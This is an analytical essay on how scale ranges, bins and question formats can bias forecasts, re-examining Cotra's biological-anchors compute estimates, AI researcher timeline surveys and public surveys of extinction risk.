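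A recent survey experiment illustrates range equalising on a linear scale. Markovits and Liu (2024), in *How do scale ceilings affect "compensation demand" survey responses?*, asked people how much they would need to be paid to make a video about their political beliefs. Respondents answered on a slider that ran from $0 to a randomly assigned maximum of $50, $100 or $200. In the 2,300 responses analysed, the average was about $36 with the $50 maximum and $125 with the $200 maximum, so quadrupling the maximum raised the average answer 3.4-fold.

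Part of that increase came from people who wanted more than $50 but couldn't say so. Markovits and Liu argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because far more people would then have chosen the $50 maximum. Their question also had no correct answer and involved no real payment, and they expect the ceiling to influence the rest of the answers less when money is at stake. Training compute does have a true value, so forecasters who know something about it should be harder to sway than people pricing an imaginary task.

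Other evidence comes from tests in which listeners rate recorded sound quality. *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* draws on about fifteen years of data from various researchers and concludes that range equalising and related biases are common in such tests. The same caution applies, because listeners rate sounds relative to one another rather than estimate a physical quantity.

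A preference for round numbers can interact with these biases. In *Relative frequencies of numerical responses in ratio estimation*, Baird, Lewis and Romer found that people comparing the sizes of shapes favoured round numbers such as multiples of ten. Every edge of an order-of-magnitude bin is a round number of this kind, so a forecaster whose best guess is "about 10^30" has to choose between the bin below and the bin above, and may choose according to how the form labels them.

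### Linear and logarithmic response scales

Lichtenstein and colleagues calculated ratios from the direct estimates of death tolls and compared them with the ratios that the earlier students had judged using the logarithmic guide. The judged ratios were more accurate when one cause was at least ten times as common as the other, and less accurate when the causes were closer together. Thinking in ratios may therefore help most with the large differences for which forecasters use logarithmic bins. But the comparison wasn't randomised and the two groups did different tasks, so the printed scale may not have contributed to the difference in accuracy.

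Percentages are a linear alternative. Lichtenstein and colleagues cited work by Teigen suggesting that dividing a total into percentages can reduce flattening. They doubted this would help with causes of death, because the largest toll was over a million times the smallest and people would struggle to express even a ratio of 3,000 to 1 in percentages. A similar problem arises with very small probabilities, and people's estimates of extinction risk differ greatly depending on whether they answer in percentages or as "1 in X".

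When children place numbers on a line, they give small numbers too much space and crowd the large ones together, much as a logarithmic scale does. Their placements become more even with schooling. Cicchini et al. (2021), in *Uncertainty and prior assumptions rather than innate logarithmic encoding explain nonlinear number*, attribute this pattern to uncertainty and to what people assume beforehand. If they are right, the pattern is not evidence that people find logarithmic forms natural, and it should weaken as people learn more about the quantity.

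The randomised study that McAndrew and colleagues proposed after the mpox outbreak would directly compare linear and logarithmic scales. Both scales would need to cover the same range to separate the effect of the scale from that of its limits. Even then, they would have different midpoints, so a preference for the midpoint could look like an effect of the scale. Repeating the comparison with several ranges would help to distinguish this preference from the effect of the scale.

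## Published forecasts of the compute that advanced AI will need

In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Cotra sorted the possibilities into categories, weighted the categories and decided how many powers of ten to cover. The effects in the earlier sections could therefore have influenced her forecast, even though she wasn't given preset bins. Many people relied on the result. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source that people deferred to about when transformative AI would arrive, after their own "inside view". The report's median date of about 2052 now looks much too late. Because Cotra published her weights and assumptions, we can estimate how much of the error could have come from categories and scales.

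### From a brain to a range of FLOP

To estimate the compute that a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, Cotra used six hypotheses, or anchors, each based on a biological quantity. Four of them start from the speed of the human brain and use the same formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate was that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. For the genome anchor, she assumed that the model would have about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one for each byte in the human genome. For the other three anchors, she inferred about 3 × 10^14 parameters from the typical design of neural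 networks at the time. The number of data points grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8.

The remaining term, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided the range from one second to 32 years "somewhat arbitrarily" into three categories of three orders of magnitude each, and spread probability evenly on a logarithmic scale within each.

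| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
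| Long horizon | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra also ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and discounted values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher values. She reasoned that if a transformative model needed only as much compute as AlphaStar, some company would already have built one. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She then added the curves together in proportion to their weights.

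### From FLOP to dates

To turn the requirement into dates, Cotra estimated how much compute a developer could afford each year. Epoch AI's explanation of the model lists her main assumptions. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit.

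The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the compute a developer could afford that year. This calculation gave about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Each FLOP estimate therefore affects the dates only through the growth rates, which determine how many years affordable compute takes to grow by each power of ten.

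### The list of anchors as a partition

The table divides 100% of the probability among seven categories, so partition dependence could affect their weights. To estimate the effect, a simplified version of the model can treat each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on its median with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, and place the final 10% of the probability above them all. The combined median is then 10^35.0 FLOP, and there is a 12.7% chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough.

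Now suppose that the weights contain a pull towards equality, with a λ of 0.3 in Clemen and Ulu's linear model. If Cotra had split the lifetime anchor in two, perhaps by ending childhood at two different ages, the anchor would have filled two of eight rows instead of one of seven. Its combined weight would have risen by 0.3 × (2/8 − 1/7), or 3.2 percentage points, and every other row would have lost about half a point. The next table shows the effects of this and other changes to the list.

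| Change to the anchors | Median (FLOP) | Chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^35.0 | 12.7% |
| Lifetime anchor split in two | 10^34.7 | 15.0% |
| Evolution anchor split in two | 10^35.2 | 12.1% |
| Three horizon anchors merged | 10^35.1 | 13.4% |
| Equal weights for all six anchors | 10^34.9 | 18.8% |
| Medium-horizon anchor only | 10^34.8 | 3.2% |

The last two rows keep 10% for "none of these". The median changes little in any row because the anchors lie fairly evenly on both sides of 10^35. Even a λ of 0.8, the highest value the laboratory markets implied, would lower the median by only about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the lifetime anchor is split.

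In his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly reports that removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the model's estimates. In the simplified version, this holds for the median but not for the tails. With only the medium-horizon anchor, the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough falls by three-quarters. The outer anchors therefore matter to anyone planning for an early arrival, even though their effects on the median nearly cancel out.

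Cotra's method of choosing weights also partly protects them from a pull towards equality. She first judged that there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less would. The evolution anchor's 10% is the difference between those figures, and the long-horizon anchor's 15% is what remained of the 80% after she weighted the anchors requiring less compute. Differences between cumulative probabilities are less sensitive to the number of categories listed, as the earlier section on interior additivity explained. She directly weighted the four anchors requiring the least compute, so a pull towards equality is most likely among them.

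Her uncertainty about the weights was much larger than any of these effects. She wrote that someone could defend 25% for "none of these", which would raise the simplified median by 1.3 orders of magnitude. She could also see someone giving only a one-third chance to the long-horizon anchor or anything that needs less compute. If the evolution anchor received the difference, the median would rise by nearly five orders of magnitude, about 20 times the effect of splitting the lifetime anchor with a λ of 0.3. Epoch AI's explanation lists the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round, and this clerical difference raises the simplified median by half an order of magnitude, a larger change than the split makes.

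Alexander used different weights in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, giving five of the anchors 20% each and the genome anchor nothing. He also changed the assumptions about spending, economic growth, chip prices and algorithms. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. We can't infer from this shift how much the weights matter, because he changed them together with the other assumptions, and some of the changes moved the median in opposite directions.

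### Choosing the spread directly

Cotra also had to give each anchor a width. In a later discussion of the report, she said she found it somewhat easier to start with the final spread of training FLOP than to derive it from her uncertainty about the model's size and about how data needs grow with size. She aimed for roughly five orders of magnitude either way, then divided that uncertainty between model size and data, depending on which seemed less certain. The simplified version has a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude, so those five orders equal two standard deviations.

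This is a reasonable shortcut, because a spread built from many separate guesses can easily end up far too wide or narrow. But it makes the width a direct judgment on a logarithmic scale, the kind of judgment that changed so much when researchers stretched the inflation scales. It is unknown whether an axis influenced Cotra at all. If the axis had covered twice as many powers of ten and she had reacted as the American households did, each anchor's spread would have doubled. In the simplified version, the median would rise only to 10^35.3, but the chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough would rise from 12.7% to 20.6%.

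She also explained that the widths depend on which anchors are listed. A brain-based anchor that allows for very small models starts to overlap with the lifetime anchor, and one that allows for very large models starts to overlap with the evolution anchor. The same possibility can therefore receive probability from two anchors, unlike with the bins on a form, which don't overlap.

### Spreading probability evenly over powers of ten

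A simpler approach would skip the anchors and spread probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the amount of compute that has already failed and the amount that would surely work. The arguments for and against this log-uniform prior, described earlier, came up in a debate about the evolution anchor. One participant defended even odds that 10^33 FLOP would be enough, given that 10^43 would be and 10^23 would not, though he wouldn't apply the rule to ranges so vast that even the exponents differ by many orders of magnitude. His critic doubted that the compute needed for brute-force evolution puts any limit on neural networks, and asked what would change if the evolutionary estimate had been 10^60 instead of 10^43.

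Suppose 90% of the probability is spread evenly across the orders of magnitude between 10^23 and an upper limit, with the other 10% above that limit. If the limit is 10^43, the median is 10^34.1, close to the anchors' median, and there is a 31.5% chance that 10^30 is enough. If the limit is 10^60, the median rises to 10^43.6 and the chance falls to 17%. The upper limit would influence the median more than anything else in the calculation, just as the highest bin on a form can.

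The evolution anchor has much less influence in a weighted mixture. Ahuja and Schmidt tested the anchor by estimating how much energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converting it into FLOP. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole body, both a little below Cotra's 10^41. Moving the evolution anchor to the lower figure changes the simplified median by only about a hundredth of an order of magnitude. An earlier calculation, based on the theoretical minimum energy for computation, gave a bound four to six orders of magnitude higher than theirs. That gap would move the median of an even spread by two to three orders of magnitude.

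The case for an even spread is therefore strongest when the upper limit comes from evidence about the method in question. For transformative AI, the limit came from a very different process, so the critic was right to doubt it. Cotra used even spreads only for horizon lengths. If she had extended this across all three horizon categories and weighted them equally, the simplified median would have risen by about a third of an order of magnitude.

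### Roodman's objection to averaging

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected to averaging the anchors. He argued that they all estimate the same quantity, so a Bayesian should multiply their probability curves together and rescale the result to total 100%. Averaging discards the information that the anchors must agree.

Averaging the anchors gives a very different distribution from multiplying them. The short- and long-horizon anchors, for example, are centred on 10^31 and 10^38. Averaging them with equal weights gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 4.3 orders of magnitude. Multiplying them gives one peak at 10^34.5, where neither anchor has much probability, and a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude. Multiplying all six anchors reduces the standard deviation to only one order of magnitude.

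The usual reply is that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like, rather than independent measurements. If short-horizon training is enough, the long-horizon anchor is wrong, and the truth need not lie between them. This reply is convincing for the three horizon anchors but weaker for the genome anchor, which Cotra found more plausible as a way to estimate how much long-horizon training an ordinary neural network would need. On that reading, the genome anchor is partly another estimate of the same quantity, so Roodman's question about how to reconcile the estimates is fair.

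However, multiplying the anchors' distributions would not solve the partition problem, because each extra anchor would count as new evidence. Listing a near-copy of the lifetime anchor would lower the centre of the combined distribution by 0.9 orders of magnitude, even if the forecaster's judgment were unbiased.

### A larger error in the growth rate

In his retrospective, Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. He draws on Epoch's data and on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's model, which built on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the estimated date moved to about 2030.

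Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. They became about 3.0 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She treated such figures as "anchoring points" and then assumed slower progress, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that no model can yet do. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks. Her starting estimate of progress was too low and she adjusted it further down, whereas people making the usual anchoring error adjust in the right direction but not far enough.

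The two-grid example from the earlier section can now be converted to time. Moving the grid upward raised the forecaster's median by 0.7 orders of magnitude. The delay in years is that shift divided by the logarithm of annual growth:

- At 3.6 times a year, it is 0.7 ÷ 0.556, or about 15 months.
- At 10.7 times a year, it is 0.7 ÷ 1.029, or about 8 months.

Splitting the lifetime anchor moves the simplified median by about five months at the slower rate and three months at the faster one. The figure of 3.6 times a year is somewhat high for the later years of Cotra's forecast. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4 to 2.6 times a year before any limits apply, and at that rate the grid effect would be 20 to 23 months.

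The grid shifts the compute requirement by a fixed number of orders of magnitude, while an error in the growth rate accumulates. The difference between growing 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year adds 0.47 orders of magnitude annually, so it exceeds the grid effect after about 18 months. The simplified median is 12 orders of magnitude above the 2020 level of 10^23 FLOP, a gap that takes about 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. The growth rate therefore mattered far more to Cotra's median date than any plausible effect of the grid.

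On the higher grid, the forecaster's 95% quantile rose from 10^31.3 to about 10^36. That adds more than eight years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and more than four and a half years at 10.7 times a year. The choice of bins matters more to someone who wants to know how late transformative AI might plausibly arrive than to someone who wants a median.

Cotra gave the compute requirement a full distribution but used single values for the growth rates, so attention to bins could not help with those rates. Alexander recounts that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her model as overconfident because of these single values. Over 20 years, the difference between the two growth rates comes to about 9.5 orders of magnitude, nearly the full width that Cotra aimed for around each anchor. Cotra agreed that algorithmic progress should have had a wide distribution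 too.

### Forecasts of compute spending

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a further comparison because participants forecast compute spending without bins. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describe a question on the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Participants gave values for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

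For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. One later estimate put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out two months after the deadline, at about $400 million, roughly 11 times the superforecasters' median and seven times the experts'. The superforecasters' forecasts also implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year until 2050, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%. Spending on the largest training runs has recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Average growth to 2050 could still be much lower, but the forecasts have been too low for the first few years.

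Some participants expected slow growth because training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, and others because they expected a shortage of data or cuts in technology companies' budgets. They were wrong, at least about the near future, and the quantile format didn't prevent these mistakes. No group answered in bins, so we can't tell whether the quantile format made the mistakes better or worse.

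Hadshar and the institute also put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's Direct Approach, a model that estimates compute requirements from the performance of existing AI systems. Epoch's own inputs gave a median date of 2036, the experts' gave 2052 and the superforecasters' gave 2065. Growth in spending made the largest difference. None of these inputs were collected in bins, but changing them moved the median by up to 29 years. The superforecasters gave even later dates when asked for them directly.

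### No randomised test on AI compute

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to different bins for AI compute. The tournament couldn't provide one, because it did not ask about the 2020 compute requirement, the quantity with the widest range. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists forecasts of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but none of that requirement.

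Cotra's model might have offered an opportunity to measure how the display affects forecasts. When she released it with the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux" and invited feedback. The research organisation Ought had connected the model to Elicit, its forecasting platform, so that readers could see other people's forecasts for various inputs. That helps readers find disagreements, but it also shows them reference numbers. An experiment would have to show different grids or reference numbers to randomly chosen groups and collect their estimates of the compute requirement before they saw anyone else's.

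## Expert surveys on when AI will reach given abilities

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and her colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach certain abilities. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that half were randomly assigned to a fixed-year format and half to a fixed-probability format, which each person kept throughout, so the two formats can be compared.

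Their main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-year group gave the probability that this would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is a fixed-value format applied to time. The fixed-probability group used a quantile format, giving the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A forecaster with a consistent view would describe the same curve in either format.

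### The same question in two formats

The fixed-probability group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, and the fixed-year group's after 34. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues had to fit curves to them, but the raw answers show the same doubling. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answer to each question.

| Chance that machines can do every task | Years until then, fixed-probability format | Years until then, fixed-year format |
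|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 30% | not asked | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 50 | beyond the last year listed |

The gap also appears for single occupations. The median respondent in the fixed-year group gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probability group, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

Earlier surveys found smaller gaps in the same direction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a regression on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, in which the fixed-probability format shortened the time to a 50% chance by about 29%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison in 2019 and gives a figure of 57%, but because the regression used the logarithm of the number of years, the coefficient in its table corresponds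 to about 43%. The paper also warns that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons made. The 2023 survey is better evidence because it was much larger.

### The years on the form

The years 10, 20 and 40 are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, since each is twice the one before. They divide the future into four bins, and the median respondent put half the probability in the last one, which is open-ended. But the listed years span only 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the format is weak evidence about forms that cover ten or twenty orders of magnitude.

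Most other questions ended at 50 years instead of 40. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept so that results would stay comparable. The 2017 paper gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, but Zhang and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2016 survey, say it used 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence.

A pull towards equal probabilities can't explain why the fixed-year format produces later dates. With four bins, the ignorance prior would put 25% of the probability before year 10, 50% before year 20 and 75% before year 40. The median answers were lower, at 10%, 30% and 50%. If those answers included a pull with a λ of 0.3, the respondents' own probabilities would be about 4%, 21% and 39%, so removing the bias would widen the gap between the formats.

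The gap would fit better with people adjusting too little from zero. Someone asked for a number of years may start from the present and stop too early, while someone asked for a probability may start from 0% and stop too low. This would produce early dates in the first format and late dates in the second. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Zhang and colleagues list the cause of the gap as a question for future research. None of these surveys randomly varied the years they asked about, either. A survey that gave some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 40 and 80 would show whether shifting the scale changes the forecast, as it did with inflation.

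### One curve from two formats

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, giving the two formats equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate. This gave a 50% chance after 24 years, or by 2047.

A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always match a respondent's three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But more flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast, so the choice of curve matters much less than the question format. Gamma curves also approach 100% eventually, so they can't represent the view that machines may never do every task.

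Averaging is reasonable when we don't know which format is better. But if one is badly biased, the average keeps part of that bias, and a reader who sees only "2047" can't tell that the two halves of the sample gave answers 17 years apart.

### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of the question had a separate effect in the same surveys. The surveys asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence and others about "full automation of labor", which requires that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked both questions in both formats. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

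| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The curves somewhat exaggerate the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. In the fixed-year format, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines could do all occupations within 50 years, the last period on the form, so the date for 50% is an extrapolation. But the raw answers also differ greatly. In 2023, the median date for a 50% chance in the fixed-probability format was 20 years away for tasks and 70 for occupations. In the fixed-year format, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

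Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they offer several possibilities. Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected. They may think of physical work only when they read about occupations, or they may estimate when employers will adopt machines instead of when machines could do the work. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over.

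Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, add that people also had to say when machines would take over that last job. This seems likely to cause at least part of the gap, because anyone who has just picked a very hard job and dated its automation to 2100 can't consistently expect full automation before then. The earlier questions may have reminded people of real obstacles, in which case the later date is the more considered one. Asking a random half of the respondents about full automation without the earlier questions would show how much those questions affect the answers.

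Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers to the two versions, which, with his other choices, gives a 50% chance by 2073. He found seven papers that cited either date from the 2023 survey, and six of them reported only the date for tasks, so his worry about selective quotation is reasonable. Still, 2073 is a compromise between two very different sets of answers. His wider summary, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, is more informative.

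### The dispute over three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented its first results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for actual progress. On average, the experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

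In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the survey's slow scenario described a great deal of progress, with AI able to handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours and household robots in some homes able to load a dishwasher. Bouchard argued that the list of scenarios would anchor people's answers and that its lowest option should have been little or no further progress.

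One of the white paper's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that "best match" already covered progress slower than the slow scenario, and that extra scenarios would make the survey more tiring and the answers worse. Other questions on the panel covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard answered that knowledgeable respondents can still be anchored, and that asking only one version of a question can't show whether that version biases the answers.

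Bouchard is right about the last point. The case for a short list is also weaker than it sounds, because a near-stagnation option would add only a sentence or two to a question that already ran to three and a half pages. Partition dependence alone would probably have a modest effect. With a λ of 0.3, a fourth option that everyone thought impossible would get 7.5%, taking 2.5 percentage points from each of the others. The descriptions could have a larger anchoring effect, but nobody has measured it.

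The author also wrote that LEAP was testing the effects of framing and would share the results. The institute does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

The blogger titotal pointed out another problem with interpreting the 23%. The question asked for a share of the panel's future votes, but the white paper originally reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. Their best prediction of the vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about votes because it can score those predictions in 2030.

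### The panel's forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent timeline forecasts come from its panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it would.

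To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI had been reached. Assuming this happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

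The two-step format makes 2050 easy to misread. An expert with these views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, because 80% of 50% is 40%. If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, the overall chance would reach 50% only around 2057. Unlike a gamma curve, this format lets people say that AGI may not arrive this century.

The same wave included a question that people could check much sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that models complete with 80% success. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only one question, but it suggests that experts can underestimate AI progress over a few months as well as decades.

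### How much of the disagreement comes from format

Question format explains only a small part of the disagreement among researchers in the same survey. In the 2023 fixed-probability group, the middle 70% of answers to the question about tasks ranged from 7 to 50 years for a 50% chance, a sevenfold spread. If the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the fixed-year group was equally spread out, the twofold gap between the formats accounts for about 12% of the total variance. A similar calculation for tasks and occupations, with equal numbers of people answering each version, gives about 27%.

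Other differences between people are at least as large. In 2016, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Differences in format can't explain much disagreement among people who answer the same question, although a poor format could still make all their forecasts too early or too late.

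Format matters more in comparisons between surveys. The dates from Grace and colleagues (2047) and LEAP (2050) are only three years apart, but half of the answers behind 2047 came from the fixed-year format. The fixed-probability half, which is closer to LEAP's method, gave 2040. LEAP's experts gave a date about ten years later on a similar format, or 17 years later counting the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100, even though their definition of AGI left out physical work. The two surveys also covered different kinds of experts, so this gap doesn't measure disagreement alone either.

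Question format can't explain why researchers' forecasts became shorter between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues used the same two formats in both years, yet the combined forecast for all tasks fell from 37 years away to 24. Even the format that produced later forecasts gave 34 years in 2023, less than the previous year's combined forecast.

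## Surveys and rating scales for catastrophic risk

Small probabilities can span as many orders of magnitude as amounts of compute. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about the chance of human extinction in two ways, the median answers were 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million. People might call both chances "unlikely", although the first is 750,000 times as large as the second.

### The public's two answers

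To compare ordinary people with the participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the online platform Prolific, for the percentage chance of the same disasters. Their answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the survey in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

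In a follow-up, the institute surveyed people from the same sample again. This time it first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each disaster.

| Group and format | Median for human extinction by 2100 | Median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
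|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public also gave much lower estimates in the follow-up for catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament's median estimates for catastrophe by 2100 were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

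With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A difference this large would decide almost any cost-benefit analysis.

The relative sizes of the risks barely changed. The median for AI-caused extinction was 40% of the median for all extinction in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may have had a fairly stable sense of which risks were larger, but no stable way to express that sense as a number. Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory would predict this, although the same pattern could result if the examples lowered both answers by about the same factor.

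Both figures are hard to accept as considered beliefs. Someone who gives extinction a 1 in 15 million chance must think it less likely than a particular newborn becoming president. But percentages can mislead too. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

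### Format, examples or the percentage scale

The follow-up both changed the answer format and added the examples, so it can't show which change lowered the estimates. Asking for percentages in the first survey may also have raised its estimates, because people then tend to think of whole numbers between 1 and 99.

In Clemen and Ulu's linear model, a small pull towards even odds, with a λ of only 0.1, would lead someone who thinks extinction practically impossible to report 5%. But the same λ can't produce the second answer, 1 in 15 million, because no report could then fall below 5%. Suleymanov's power model can turn 1 in 15 million into 5% with a power of about 0.18, but people would have to flatten their beliefs far more than his students usually did. In either model, the strength of the pull would have to differ greatly between the formats.

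In the percentage survey, the public's median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%. Many respondents were therefore willing to write several decimal places, so a strict limit at 1% can't be the explanation. They may still have found whole numbers natural for a date as distant as 2100.

The examples probably affected the answers. People may have used the bottom of the list to express "extremely unlikely". Karger reported that when the institute removed the rarest examples in a further survey, several people chose the lowest number that remained. He said they could have been badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low. In both cases, the number they gave depended on where the list ended. People probably weren't drawn to the middle of the list, because the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between the coin toss and the newborn president is about 1 in 4,500, far above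 the median answers.

Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about how the odds format alone would affect answers. One argued that odds should produce lower answers because people mostly meet odds in connection with rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages in connection with events like elections. The same person also observed that "0.1%" sounds low while "1 in 1,000" sounds high, so someone who wants to express a low risk might give a lower probability when answering in odds. A randomised experiment could settle this by assigning new respondents to the following versions.

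| Answer format | Examples shown | What it would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | None | Baseline for the other versions |
| "1 in X" | None | The odds format, compared with the baseline |
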